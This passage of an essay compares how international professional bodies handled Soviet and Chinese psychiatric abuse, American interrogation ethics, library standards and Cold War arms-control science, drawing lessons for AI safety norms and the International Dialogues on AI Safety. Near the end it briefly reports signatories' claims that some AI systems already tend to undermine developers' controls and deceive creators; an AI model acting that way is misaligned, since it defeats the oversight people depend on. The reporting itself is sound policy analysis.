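The Soviet delegates also objected, reasonably, that nobody could reject a diagnosis without examining the patient or the records. Just before the vote they gave delegates the psychiatric records of some dissidents, and the WPA's president thought this helped make the result close. But over the next few years the Soviet society gave the new review committee little information and allowed no independent examinations.

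Western societies prepared to expel the Soviet society at the next congress, in Vienna in July 1983, but it resigned that January, complaining of a "slanderous campaign". Sidney Bloch, a psychiatrist who had co-written two books on the abuse, considered expulsion virtually certain (Bloch (1989), in *Athens and beyond*). Melvin Sabshin, then medical director of the American Psychiatric Association, expected a close vote but thought expulsion would have passed. In Vienna the Royal College proposed that the Soviets could return once they showed "sincere co-operation" and there was concrete evidence of improvement.

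### What the American visitors found

The Soviet Foreign Ministry agreed to let a US government delegation examine patients in February and March 1989, over the objections of the country's leading psychiatrists. The Americans chose which patients to see. According to *Soviet Psychiatry and Human Rights*, they picked four hospitals to inspect, two of them special hospitals, a week before they arrived.

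The Americans originally listed 37 patients. Four dropped off the list because they had died, emigrated or gone to an ordinary prison, or because too little was known about them. Soviet officials discharged 17 of the other 33 before or during the visit. The delegation reviewed 27 cases, including 15 of people still in hospital. Nine of the 15 had severe psychotic disorders, and six had no mental disorder by American or international criteria. Hospital staff released one of the six the day after the delegation left, but the other five remained in detention for months.

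The delegation concluded that the authorities had confined most of the 27 for political reasons. The sample was small and came from lists of suspected abuse, so it does not show what share of all Soviet patients were dissidents. Most of the nine people with psychotic disorders were on a list from the State Department, which had pressed the American Psychiatric Association to add cases it had not verified.

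Former patients also told the Americans that courts had tried nearly all of them in their absence, and that reviews of whether they should stay in hospital usually took less than ten minutes. A new law had been in force for a year but seemed to have changed little. The government had announced that it was moving special hospitals from the Interior Ministry to the Health Ministry, but the staff and buildings were the same. The delegation could neither prove nor rule out that new political confinements were taking place.

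### Readmission at Athens

The American report should have given other national societies evidence on which to vote, but it did not appear until July 1989. Human Rights Watch attributed the delay to several causes, including State Department pressure to soften the report's conclusions. By the time it appeared, the WPA's executive committee had granted the Soviet society provisional membership, and many national societies had decided how to vote at the October congress in Athens.

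Yury Reshetov, a diplomat, led the Soviet delegation's negotiations at Athens. The Soviet doctors denied all political abuse, and Reshetov at first conceded only that it "could have taken place". Western delegates told him to acknowledge the abuse or stay out of the association. He agreed to a statement that "previous political conditions created an environment in which psychiatric abuse occurred", including for political reasons. The Soviet society also withdrew, in writing, its 1983 accusation of slander.

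The congress readmitted the society by 291 votes to 45, with 19 abstentions. A WPA committee was to visit within a year, and if it found that political abuse continued, the association would call a special meeting to consider suspension. The congress also admitted the Independent Psychiatric Association, a small Moscow group that had been exposing abuse.

On their return, the official delegates described Athens as a triumph, and most of the Soviet press left out the conditions. One delegate asked the WPA to change "occurred" to "may have occurred", but it refused. Officials then helped set up a rival group that claimed to be the real Independent Psychiatric Association. Human Rights Watch argued in 1990 that readmission had largely removed the incentive to reform. The WPA's follow-up team did not visit until 1991, the year the Soviet Union broke up.

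### The association or Gorbachev?

Van Voren believes that isolation worked because loss of face played an important part in ending the abuse. He took part in the campaign and has an interest in its success, but some evidence supports him. Four of the patients whom the Americans had found sane were released around the time of the Athens congress, and it is hard to see why the Soviet delegation would have admitted any abuse unless its place in the WPA depended on it.

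The timing of the earlier releases suggests that they owed more to Mikhail Gorbachev than to pressure from the WPA. Before 1986, the number of known political prisoners in psychiatric hospitals had stayed between 200 and 300 for many years, despite the censure and the resignation. After Gorbachev came to power in 1985, the authorities quietly released about 70 activists in 1986 and 1987, and another 30 to 40 during and after the negotiations over the American visit. In January 1988, with the releases well under way, Soviet psychiatric leaders were still demanding an apology from the WPA.

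Peter Reddaway, a historian of Soviet dissent and Bloch's co-author, warned in 1989 that sporadic new internments were still occurring and that the system could quickly start processing large numbers of victims again under a repressive leader (Reddaway, *The current situation in Soviet psychiatry regarding political abuses* (1989)). If he was right, the improvement depended on who ran the country and had not been secured by the profession. A 2002 Human Rights Watch report traced the Soviet admission at Athens to pressure from the Soviet press, freed victims and the American report. All three depended on Gorbachev's willingness to allow them.

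The WPA probably had more influence over the admission than over the releases. A reforming foreign ministry wanted to repair the country's reputation, and the association offered a way to do so, with a set date and a clear condition. Before the reforms, the government had ignored the same penalty for years. The campaign may have kept the number of victims from growing before 1986, but the available counts cannot show whether it did.

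### South Africa: back in without conditions

Steve Biko, a leader of the Black Consciousness movement, died in police custody in September 1977 after doctors had failed to treat his head injuries properly. One of the doctors, Benjamin Tucker, belonged to the Medical Association of South Africa. The association refused to condemn him or end his membership, according to the Mail & Guardian, and the regulator, the South African Medical and Dental Council, cleared him.

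The South African association left the World Medical Association (WMA) in the same period, but accounts differ on when and why. The WMA says the association withdrew in 1977 under international pressure over Biko's death. Gaddas and Ben Saad (2026), in *The World Medical Association*, date the withdrawal to 1975 and link it to an earlier failure to protect doctors who exposed the abuse of detainees.

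The WMA readmitted the association in 1981, when apartheid was still in force and neither Tucker nor his colleague Ivor Lang had been punished. Daniel Ncayiyana found in the files of the South African association's journal that the association's officers had recently been suppressing doctors' letters about Biko (*The unpublished letters on Steve Biko*). Anti-apartheid activists in South Africa, Britain and the United States helped to generate outrage at the readmission (Mbali (2014), in *A Matter of Conscience*). Gaddas and Ben Saad report that the World Health Organization broke off official ties with the WMA from 1982 to 1987.

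The South African doctors' association began to change in the 1980s. Supporters of readmission could argue that contact encouraged reform, but much of the pressure came from elsewhere. In December 1982 dissatisfied doctors founded a rival body, the National Medical and Dental Association. Other doctors went to court, and in January 1985 judges ordered the regulator to hold a proper inquiry. The regulator struck Tucker off and reprimanded Lang, according to South African History Online's *Medical Association agrees to investigate Biko’s death*. The WMA had given up its leverage four years earlier by readmitting the association without conditions comparable to those the psychiatrists later set at Athens.

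### China: cooperation in place of an investigation

In *Judicial Psychiatry in China*, the British researcher Robin Munro drew partly on China's own legal and medical literature to accuse Chinese psychiatrists of confining political dissidents and followers of Falun Gong. The WPA's outgoing president, Juan José López-Ibor, told UPI (2002) that the association had received more than 500 complaints about Falun Gong cases by August 2002. At its congress in Yokohama that month, the association voted, with the Chinese delegates' support, to seek an inspection of Chinese hospitals. López-Ibor said that inspectors must be able to go anywhere and see anyone, but conceded that China had the final say (Southeast Missourian, *Group plans inspection of Chinese mental hospitals*).

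In January 2004, after a meeting in Beijing that included a vice-minister of health, the WPA's leaders reported that China would allow an independent investigation. Alan Stone, a Harvard professor of law and psychiatry whom the WPA had appointed to its task force, wrote in Psychiatric Times that this would be an astonishing achievement if true. According to China Digital Times' *The Plight of the Falun Gong* (2004), the Chinese Society of Psychiatrists then refused to allow it, apparently because the authorities told it to.

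In May 2004 the WPA settled for a joint statement with the Chinese society, acknowledging that the society had cooperated in a three-year investigation (Psychiatric News' *WPA, Chinese Psychiatrists Agree On Psychiatry Abuse Charges*). Both sides accepted that some psychiatrists had mistaken spiritual beliefs for delusions, but attributed this to poor training rather than systematic abuse. In February 2005 seven WPA experts, including Stone, went to Beijing to discuss diagnosis, ethics and law with Chinese psychiatrists (Stone (2005)).

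Raymond Freebury, who had chaired the American Psychiatric Association's committee on international abuse, called for China's expulsion and cited the Soviet precedent. The WPA's president, Ahmed Okasha, defended the association's approach in the Psychiatric News article *WPA Continues to Pursue Concerns About Chinese Psychiatric Abuses*. Expulsion might not have opened any Chinese hospitals to outsiders, since the Soviet Union opened its own only when its government decided to. The Beijing meeting may also have taught some psychiatrists to be more careful. But the WPA endorsed an explanation it had been unable to test. In 2016 van Voren wrote that political abuse had been frequent and ongoing in China throughout the century, and that victims included petitioners who had travelled to Beijing to complain about local officials.

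### The American Psychological Association and the Pentagon

Associations in democracies also bend to their governments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government authorised harsh interrogation methods, including sleep deprivation and, for the CIA, waterboarding. Psychologists helped carry them out. Their involvement could be legally useful, since the Justice Department had advised the CIA that interrogators could show, by "consulting with experts", that they did not intend to cause severe mental pain.

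In June 2005 the American Psychological Association, a separate body from the American Psychiatric Association, convened a task force on the ethics of taking part in interrogations. Some of its members worked for the Defense Department. In three days the task force concluded that psychologists could ethically help with interrogations and produced a report with 12 guidelines. Within a week the association's board adopted the guidelines as policy in an emergency session.

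Critics had suspected collusion for years, and in November 2014 the board hired David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015) drew on more than 50,000 documents and interviews with 148 people. It concluded that key officials had colluded with the Defense Department to issue "loose, high-level ethical guidelines", as summarised in *Torture report 'will help define the meaning of psychology'* (Sutton, 2015). The association had wanted to please the department, an important source of work and prestige for psychologists. Its ethics director, who drafted most of the task force's report, later helped train psychologists who advised interrogators, as a Defense Department contractor. The association had also mishandled ethics complaints against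 national security psychologists.

Hoffman's team had no subpoena power or security clearance, and a few important witnesses refused to meet them. Defenders of the policy called the criticism baseless, and several people the report blamed later sued for defamation. But the association's own emails supplied much of the evidence, and its board accepted the findings. In August 2015, more than six years after the harsh methods were banned, its governing council voted almost unanimously to bar psychologists from national security interrogations. The Pentagon then sharply reduced their role at Guantánamo Bay.

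The pressure for this change came from dissenting members, journalists and human rights groups. No world federation had threatened the association. Gaddas and Ben Saad make a similar point about the WMA, which took no action against the American Medical Association after military medical staff were implicated in abuses at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq.

American psychiatrists took a firmer position, opposing their members' participation in such interrogations. Richard Bonnie, a law professor who had been on the 1989 delegation, attributed this partly to the Soviet dispute, which had shown the danger of letting the state use doctors' skills for purposes other than treatment (Psychiatric News' *Rift Changed U.S. Psychiatry*). The campaign against the Soviet society may therefore have also influenced the societies that led it.

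### Pressure from outside or influence within

A federation has most leverage over a society that wants to join or return. The WPA used that leverage at Athens, though it had few ways to enforce the conditions afterwards. A member society can exert influence from within only if it can change what its government does, and the Chinese society could not even keep its agreement to an inspection. The American association had more freedom, but its leaders chose to accommodate the Pentagon. An AI practitioners' association could face the same temptation, since several leading developers do defence work.

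Van Voren supported isolating the Soviet psychiatric society but now favours contact with Russian psychiatrists. Ordinary Soviet psychiatrists lost nothing when their leaders were shut out, because they had no access to foreign colleagues, but today's Russian psychiatrists can take part in international work. He estimates that 80 to 90 percent of them know no second language, which lets senior figures claim that the rest of the world accepts "sluggish schizophrenia". He would translate key texts into Russian and offer training in ethics and human rights. Cases of political abuse have increased in Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan since 2000, though not on the Soviet scale, and he still sees a use for public pressure. He credits international attention with the release of the Russian protester Mikhail Kosenko after six months in hospital.

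Contact can also give the approval that the Soviet leaders wanted. In April 2021 the WPA publicly congratulated Anatoly Smulevich on his 90th birthday and thanked him for his contribution to psychiatry. He had been one of the main researchers on sluggish schizophrenia (van Voren, 2021, *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia*).

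## Shared technique and disputed values: librarianship

The International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA), founded in 1927, tried to spread two very different norms among its members: a common format for catalogue records and the defence of free access to information. Soviet librarians joined in the late 1950s and mainland China's association in 1981. Both countries turned the format into national standards but continued to control what their libraries could lend.

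### Librarians in the Cold War

IFLA's leaders held the federation together by avoiding political disputes. *With Malice toward None* (Davis, 2000) describes a federation that ignored the politics of member states and encouraged their librarians to cooperate. The Soviet Union held a vice-presidency on IFLA's board, according to *Az IFLA és a hidegháború* (Papp, 2000), a Hungarian summary of Davis's article.

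In August 1968, Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia while IFLA was meeting in Frankfurt. Herman Liebaers, a Belgian librarian who became IFLA's president the next year, spent that night going between the two delegations' hotels. Liebaers (1998), in *Towards Edinburgh 75*, recalls that the outgoing president told the closing session that IFLA's aims were "completely non-political". The members nonetheless voted unanimously to postpone their next conference, planned for Moscow, and met in Copenhagen instead. The Czechoslovak librarians Liebaers knew in the federation all lost their jobs.

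Soviet officials delayed visas for the 1970 Moscow conference so long that the Israeli delegates got no further than Vienna airport, Papp reports. At the 1985 conference in Chicago, Daniel Boorstin, the Librarian of Congress, attacked the Soviet Union for stifling the free flow of ideas. The Soviet delegation protested formally, and IFLA's leaders promised to prevent such incidents in future. They were protecting a forum in which Soviet and American librarians could work together, but they were also discouraging criticism of censorship.

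### A record that anyone can read

The work on catalogues began in Copenhagen in 1969, when IFLA's cataloguing committee sponsored a meeting of experts. National rules differed in what they recorded about a book and in what order, so a library that bought a foreign book often had to describe it again. The experts wanted an agency in each country to describe everything published there, in a form that libraries elsewhere could reuse.

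IFLA published its International Standard Bibliographic Description (ISBD) for books in 1971. It fixes which facts a cataloguer records, their order and the punctuation between them, so that a reader can recognise each fact without knowing the language, as IFLA's *About the ISBD* explains. Here is a record for an invented Russian book, followed by the same record in English:

> Мосты Волги : история строительства / А. Петров ; под редакцией И. Орловой. — 2-е изд. — Москва : Маяк, 1984. — 212 с. : ил. ; 22 см
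>
> Bridges of the Volga : a history of their construction / A. Petrov ; edited by I. Orlova. — 2nd ed. — Moscow : Mayak, 1984. — 212 p. : ill. ; 22 cm

A full stop and a dash begin each new part of the record. In the first part, a colon comes before the subtitle, a slash before the author, and a semicolon before anyone else who contributed. The place, publisher and year come after the edition, followed by the number of pages, a note of any illustrations, and the book's height. A librarian in Lyon who knows no Russian can still tell from the order and punctuation that Маяк is the publisher.

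The current standard has nine such parts, according to Dublin Core's *International Standard Bibliographic Description*. The example leaves out the type of content, details specific to certain materials (such as the scale of a map), the series, notes and the identifying number.

### How the format spread

IFLA first issued the standard as a set of recommendations. In 1973 it held a meeting in Grenoble to agree on a revision, and invited organisations that had adopted the text, were considering it or had sent comments. IFLA also published lists of the organisations using the standard. The Council on Library Resources in Washington funded the cataloguing office in London through a three-year grant made in 1971, according to Campbell (2002), in *IFLA: Library Universality in a Divided World*.

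The Soviet Union drew on the ISBD for its 1976 state standard on bibliographic description, GOST 7.1-76, and followed it more closely in a 1984 replacement. Soviet state standards had the force of law, so Soviet libraries had to use a format that IFLA could only recommend. China issued its first national standard based on the ISBD, GB 3792.1, in 1983, two years after its library association joined IFLA. During the 1980s IFLA revised the ISBD to suit books in non-Roman scripts.

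Both countries have kept up with later versions. In 2014 the Russian Library Association and the Russian State Library published IFLA's *Международное стандартное библиографическое описание*, a translation of the 2011 edition. Aseeva and Bahturina explain in *Stability and development* that Russia's 2018 national standard also follows the ISBD. China updated its own standard in 2021. Ukraine adopted the previous Russian text, from 2003, as a national standard in 2006, so Russian and Ukrainian libraries were describing books by closely related rules when Russia invaded in 2022.

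In 2000, Byrum's *The birth and re-birth of the ISBDs* called the format "nearly universally applied". Byrum gave no count, and he was not a neutral judge, because he worked at the Library of Congress and was reporting on the standard's revision. But catalogue records are public, and any librarian who receives one from abroad can see whether it follows the format. This makes decoupling harder than it was in Soviet psychiatry, where outsiders could not examine the patients.

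A library could follow the format perfectly and still censor. Soviet libraries kept politically unacceptable books in closed collections that readers needed special permission to use. A speaker recalled in a 1998 conference paper published by IFLA that Soviet officials had considered libraries the best places to control access to publications. The authorities began to open these collections in 1987, under Gorbachev, a decade before IFLA had a committee on free access.

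### A code that expects no compliance

IFLA set up its Committee on Free Access to Information and Freedom of Expression (FAIFE) in 1997. Its 17 members monitor censorship, advise IFLA on policy and respond to violations. In its first decade, the committee sent missions to Cuba, Kosovo, Tunisia, and Israel and the Palestinian territories (Rösch 2011, *Library Ethics on an International Level*). It also drafted the 2002 Internet Manifesto, which called for uncensored internet access for library users. More than 30 library associations adopted it.

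National codes of ethics for librarians were already common when IFLA released its international code at its Helsinki conference in August 2012. Rösch reports that of 122 countries surveyed in 2010, 59 had a code, 51 did not and 12 did not answer the question. IFLA's code commits librarians to free access for all and to rejecting censorship, including by "states, governments, or religious or civil society institutions". But IFLA states in the preamble that "full compliance with this code is not expected" and recommends the text as suggestions for national associations to adapt.

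The wording was sensible for a federation with members in both democracies and dictatorships, since a Cuban or Chinese association could endorse the code without promising to defy its government. The wording also means that IFLA cannot penalise anyone for breaching the code. Almost 700 librarians replied to IFLA's 2025 survey about the code, and one of the main findings was the importance of taking local culture into account (infoDOCKET's *A Constant Priority but Changing Responsibilities* (2025)).

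### What national codes have in common

*A global perspective on library association codes of ethics* (Shachaf, 2005) compared the English versions of national codes from 28 countries and sorted their principles into twenty categories. The most frequent were professional development, integrity, confidentiality or privacy, and free and equal access to information. Democracy, responsibility toward society, and copyright each appeared in fewer than half of the codes.

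Foster and McMenemy (2012), in *Do librarians have a shared set of values?*, checked 36 codes of ethics against eight values proposed by Michael Gorman, a British-born librarian who worked in the United States. The average code contained five of them. Service, privacy, equity of access, stewardship of collections and intellectual freedom were the most common, and rationalism was the least common. Gorman's list reflects a Western view of the profession, so a country's librarians may have values of their own even if their code contains few of his.

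Codes often named the same value but meant different things by it. Only some limited their principles to what national law allowed. Codes from the Asia-Pacific region emphasized the power of the state more, while those from countries that had recently experienced conflict or colonial rule expressed stewardship and democracy more strongly. *Information ethical dilemmas* points out that Foster and McMenemy also found codes that expected loyalty to the employer or the state. A librarian bound by such a code has no clear professional ground for refusing an order to remove a book.

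Neither study measured what librarians did. *Information ethics* describes codes as the "public face" that professions adopt on ethical questions, which is a fair account of what researchers can learn from them. Cuba's association has a code, and IFLA has listed it alongside those of Finland and France. Conversely, librarians whose association's code never mentions democracy may regularly resist censorship. American school boards have removed thousands of books over the objections of librarians whose association has one of the oldest codes in the profession, so even a code that librarians believe in may not determine which books a library keeps.

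Both studies also appeared before IFLA released its 2012 code. Repeating them could show whether national associations have since moved towards that code, although this would again measure only adoption.

### Cuba and Russia

In 1998 some Cubans began to run "independent libraries", saying that state libraries held little that criticised Fidel Castro's government. According to the American Library Association's (ALA) *Report on Cuban issue*, the International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA) documented repression of these libraries in September 1999, and library organisations in Spain, Denmark, the Netherlands and Canada condemned it. The Cuban library association and its supporters abroad regarded the owners as political activists backed by Washington. An ALA committee could not establish whose claims were accurate and recommended no action (ALA 2008).

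Two IFLA officials joined an American delegation that visited both kinds of library in May 2001. That August, IFLA's council merged two rival drafts into one resolution. According to the text reproduced by IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, the council expressed concern about the effects of the US embargo on Cuban libraries. It also urged the US government to share books widely with Cuba's libraries, not just with independent groups that "represent US political interests". Cuban librarians still complained, in *Cuban Libraries*, that FAIFE had written two special reports on Cuba and none on any other country.

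IFLA's attention did not protect the independent librarians. In March 2003 the Cuban government imprisoned 75 dissidents, several of whom ran independent libraries. The following January, IFLA protested against a planned Cuban law to restrict internet access further (*Librarians' deep concern over Cuba's move to restrict Internet access*, 2004). IFLA could not penalize Cuba, and a government willing to jail librarians had little reason to fear a protest statement.

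Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Ukrainian Library Association asked IFLA to exclude all Russian members. In a second appeal on 16 March, the Ukrainian Library Association (2022) argued that all of Russian society should be held responsible for the army's atrocities. IFLA's board unanimously refused on 18 March. IFLA (2022) explained that it lacked proof that the Russian members themselves had behaved in a way that justified exclusion under its statutes. But it decided not to take part in events in Russia, and it rejected the Russian association's application to exhibit at that year's congress, citing safety concerns.

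The Ukrainian association also complained that no Russian librarian had called the war a war. But from early March 2022, Russians who contradicted the official account of the fighting risked up to 15 years in prison, so the librarians' silence is weak evidence of what they thought.

Other library bodies took a harder line. Bibliotheca Baltica, a network of libraries around the Baltic Sea, expelled its Russian and Belarusian members, according to the National Library of Poland's *Bibliotheca Baltica expeled its member libraries from Russia and Belarus* (2022). IATUL, an association of university libraries, suspended active cooperation for 2022–2023. Russia's national librarians automatically lost their places in the Conference of European National Librarians, which admits only librarians from Council of Europe member states and the Vatican, because the Council had just expelled Russia.

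### Why the format spread further

Each country that adopted the format made it more useful to the others, because a library in Moscow could use records from London and a library in London could use records from Moscow. The format also posed no threat to the state, because it governed how librarians described books, not which books libraries held. With free access, by contrast, the Soviet government would have gained nothing from opening its closed collections in return for France keeping French collections open, and it would have lost control over what its citizens read.

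Disputes over values also put librarians at much greater personal risk than adopting the ISBD did. In 2015 Russian police arrested Natalya Sharina, the director of Moscow's Library of Ukrainian Literature, over books they considered extremist, and in 2017 a court gave her a suspended four-year sentence.

The comparison is imperfect because the format had a 26-year head start on FAIFE, American funding, and support from national libraries that were computerizing their catalogues. Cataloguers could also follow it exactly, while free access is a broad principle that even its supporters interpret differently. Some of the gap may therefore come from precision and timing. Still, a more precise rule against censorship would have made it clearer what governments were refusing, and probably made them more reluctant to accept it.

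### Which AI norms resemble the catalogue format

Some proposed AI safety norms have much in common with the catalogue format, while others would meet the same resistance as free access.

| Possible norm | What both sides gain | What a government or company risks | Can outsiders see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common format for incident reports | Lessons from each other's failures | Little from the format, more from disclosure | A badly written report, yes; a missing one, often no |
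| Shared test methods | Comparable results and less duplicated work | Exposure of weaknesses or sensitive abilities | Yes, if they can repeat the test |
| Limits on surveillance | Little, for a government that relies on it | Loss of a means of control | Rarely |
| Limits on the pace of development | Lower shared danger, if all comply | Falling behind a rival that cheats | Only in part |

The closest AI equivalent of the ISBD would be a standard format for incident reports. Developers in the United States and China could agree to record, in a fixed order, which model was involved, what its task was, what access its operators had given it, what went wrong and how the developers found out. The registry of serious incidents that about 400 scientists requested in October 2026 and the incident channel that the two governments agreed to create in September would both need something like this. But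 the format would not oblige companies to report incidents, just as the ISBD never obliged libraries to lend books.

Countries can share test methods even when they disagree about how a technology should be used. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory, runs public tests of face-recognition software, and Chinese companies including Yitu and SenseTime submitted their programs and ranked near the top. In October 2019 the US government put both companies under export restrictions, accusing them of involvement in the repression of Uighurs in Xinjiang. By taking the tests, the companies had accepted an American measure of accuracy but no limit on whom their software should identify. Tests for dangerous abilities in AI systems, such as helping to build a weapon, would be harder to share across borders, because a detailed test can reveal what its designers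 know.

A limit on the pace of development would be harder to spread than a limit on surveillance in one way, because even a government that wanted it would fear that its rival was secretly continuing. It might be easier in another, because every country would benefit if the danger were real and all of them complied. Soviet censors had no such shared benefit to gain. Agreement would depend on whether governments believed in the danger and could check each other's compliance, and a professional code containing only a call for restraint would help with neither.

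Technical norms can nonetheless make it easier to see when someone violates a value. In July 2020, days after Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, journalists searched the city's public library catalogue and found that books by the activist Joshua Wong were unavailable and under review. The catalogue let outsiders identify the titles within days, though it did not stop their removal. An AI incident registry could do something similar if developers had to list every model they deployed, including those with no reported incidents, because investigators could then ask about the gaps.

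## Scientists who advise their own governments: arms control and AI safety dialogues

Limits on dangerous AI systems would require much more from governments than librarians needed to adopt a common catalogue format, and most of the people who understand those systems can only advise their governments. Nuclear scientists were in the same position during the Cold War. American and Soviet researchers met privately, argued about weapons and went home to brief officials. They could not enforce their views by withholding certificates or expelling people from a professional society, so their influence depended on whether leaders listened.

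### How agreement among experts could become policy

The American political scientist Peter Haas gave the standard account of epistemic communities in 1992, in his introduction to a special issue of the journal International Organization. He wrote that members of such a network have recognised expertise that bears on policy, and that they share beliefs about causes, policy aims, values that give them a reason to act, and standards for judging whether a claim is true. This combination distinguishes them from interest groups, whose members may share values and aims without agreeing on causes, and from scientific disciplines, whose members share methods but may want opposite policies.

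In Haas's account, ministers who face an unfamiliar problem, often after a shock, can't tell which policy would serve their country, so they ask experts. If experts in several capitals already agree, their governments hear the same diagnosis and advice. Some of the experts then take official posts, which helps the advice outlast the crisis. Policies converge without any government pressuring another. Haas had studied this in pollution control around the Mediterranean, where countries that brought marine scientists into government took stronger measures than those that didn't.

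### Missile defence and the Pugwash meetings

In the same special issue, Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear arms control. Around 1960, strategists at Harvard, MIT and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, concluded that defending cities against missiles could make war more likely. Two hostile countries hold back from attacking because each knows the other could retaliate. If one builds good defences, it may hope to destroy most of the enemy's missiles in a first strike and shoot down the rest. The other side, fearing this, builds more missiles or is tempted to strike first in a crisis. On this reasoning, both countries are safer if both remain vulnerable to retaliation.

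Adler's account departs from Haas's basic mechanism because the experts did not already agree across borders. Americans worked out the theory among themselves, and the Kennedy administration brought some of them and many of their ideas into government. Soviet officials heard the argument later, from American scientists and negotiators. Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin rejected it at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, and defended anti-missile systems as a way of saving lives. Yet in May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors per site.

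Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) uses Soviet archives and interviews to explain the Soviet Union's change of position on missile defences. It gives much of the credit to the Pugwash Conferences, private meetings that began in 1957 when 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. At the 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper against missile defences. The Soviet participants disagreed at first, but several senior members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, who had access to officials in Moscow, came to accept the argument. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, also wrote to the leadership in July 1967 in favour of an American proposal to halt such defences. The leaders did not let him publish his views.

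Evangelista thought that few people in the Soviet system could reach the leadership, but a scientist with a patron at the top could change policy quickly. American scientists could meet officials more easily, but then had to win over Congress, the armed forces and rival agencies.

Sceptics reply that leaders used the experts when it suited them. The Soviet defences around Moscow were expensive and could not have stopped a large attack, particularly once the United States began putting several warheads on each missile. Soviet leaders also had reason to fear that American defensive technology would overtake theirs. In Washington, the Senate came within one vote of blocking the American system in 1969, so President Nixon was bargaining with a programme he might have lost anyway. The Communist Party also controlled which Soviet scientists travelled to Pugwash meetings.

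These interests largely explain why a treaty suited both governments by 1972. The best evidence for persuasion is that Soviet officials not only changed their policy but also began to argue that defences would fuel the arms race. But a government that wanted the treaty for other reasons could have borrowed the argument.

### Listening for nuclear tests

Scientists had less success with a ban on nuclear tests. In the summer of 1958, experts from eight Western and Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva and agreed within two months on a monitoring network of about 170 land stations and some ships. New American data soon suggested that small underground explosions would be harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had assumed. Governments then argued over how often inspectors could visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 Moscow was offering three visits a year and Washington wanted seven. That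 year's treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

Underground testing continued into the 1980s, and the Reagan administration argued that nobody could verify a complete ban. Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985. The following May, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near both countries' test sites. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the council, worked with Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy who also advised Gorbachev. By July, American seismologists were recording near the main Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan.

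The hard rock there carried seismic waves so well that the instruments could detect small explosions from far away. The recordings also supported seismologists who believed that a Soviet test shook distant instruments more than an American test of the same size. That evidence weakened American accusations that Soviet tests had exceeded an agreed limit of 150 kilotons.

The project supports both sides of the argument. Without the scientists, American instruments probably would not have reached the edge of a secret Soviet test site in 1986. But Gorbachev had already stopped testing and wanted to embarrass Washington for not doing the same. After Soviet tests resumed in February 1987, officials made the Americans switch off their instruments during explosions. The seismologists had answered a serious objection to a ban, but governments also had to want one. The United States went on testing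 until Congress imposed a moratorium in 1992, and the complete ban opened for signature in 1996 is still not in force.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

AI scientists have taken the Cold War meetings as a model. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which the non-profit Safe AI Forum organises. They noted in their joint statement that coordination between scientists and governments had helped to avert nuclear war. According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), four scientists convened the first dialogue: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, and Zhang is a former president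 of the technology company Baidu.

The group has met five times, most recently at the Royal Society in London, according to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) from AIR, the institute Zhang founded at Tsinghua.

| Meeting | Main concern | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of frontier AI | Coordinated safety research and governance, with developers spending at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
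| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic risks from future systems | Bans on systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | Enforcing those red lines | Emergency agreements between countries, proof of safety from developers, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people | Safety checks before and after release, red lines that outsiders can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start |
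| London, April 2026 | AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological misuse | Joint action by governments to prevent both |

The warnings have become more immediate. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that earlier statements placed most of the dangers in the future, while the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems already showed a tendency to undermine their developers' controls. Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation whose head signed the Shanghai statement. The London signatories warned that, on current trends, attackers outside government with limited technical ability could master some state-level hacking methods within a year.

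The statements say little about penalties. The main exception came from Venice, where signatories suggested making market access conditional on meeting global standards, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. This condition would work much as state boiler laws did for the ASME stamp, but a government would have to impose it.

Many participants have access to people in power. At the Venice meeting, computer scientists worked with governance experts such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who advises China's cabinet, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024). Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, has signed three of the statements. After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, participants presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials and company executives. The organisers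 reported that officials in Beijing were enthusiastic, but those officials did not promise to adopt the red lines.

The group has many of the features Haas described, but it does not represent the whole field. Yann LeCun disagrees with it about the recent incidents, partly over what caused them. Within the group, Fu and Bengio disagree about whether developers should release their most capable models for anyone to download. Bengio has warned that this could lead to catastrophe, while Fu has argued that open models make problems easier to find. Many of China's leading developers release open models, so her view also fits her country's commercial interests.

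### Common research priorities and a common evidence base

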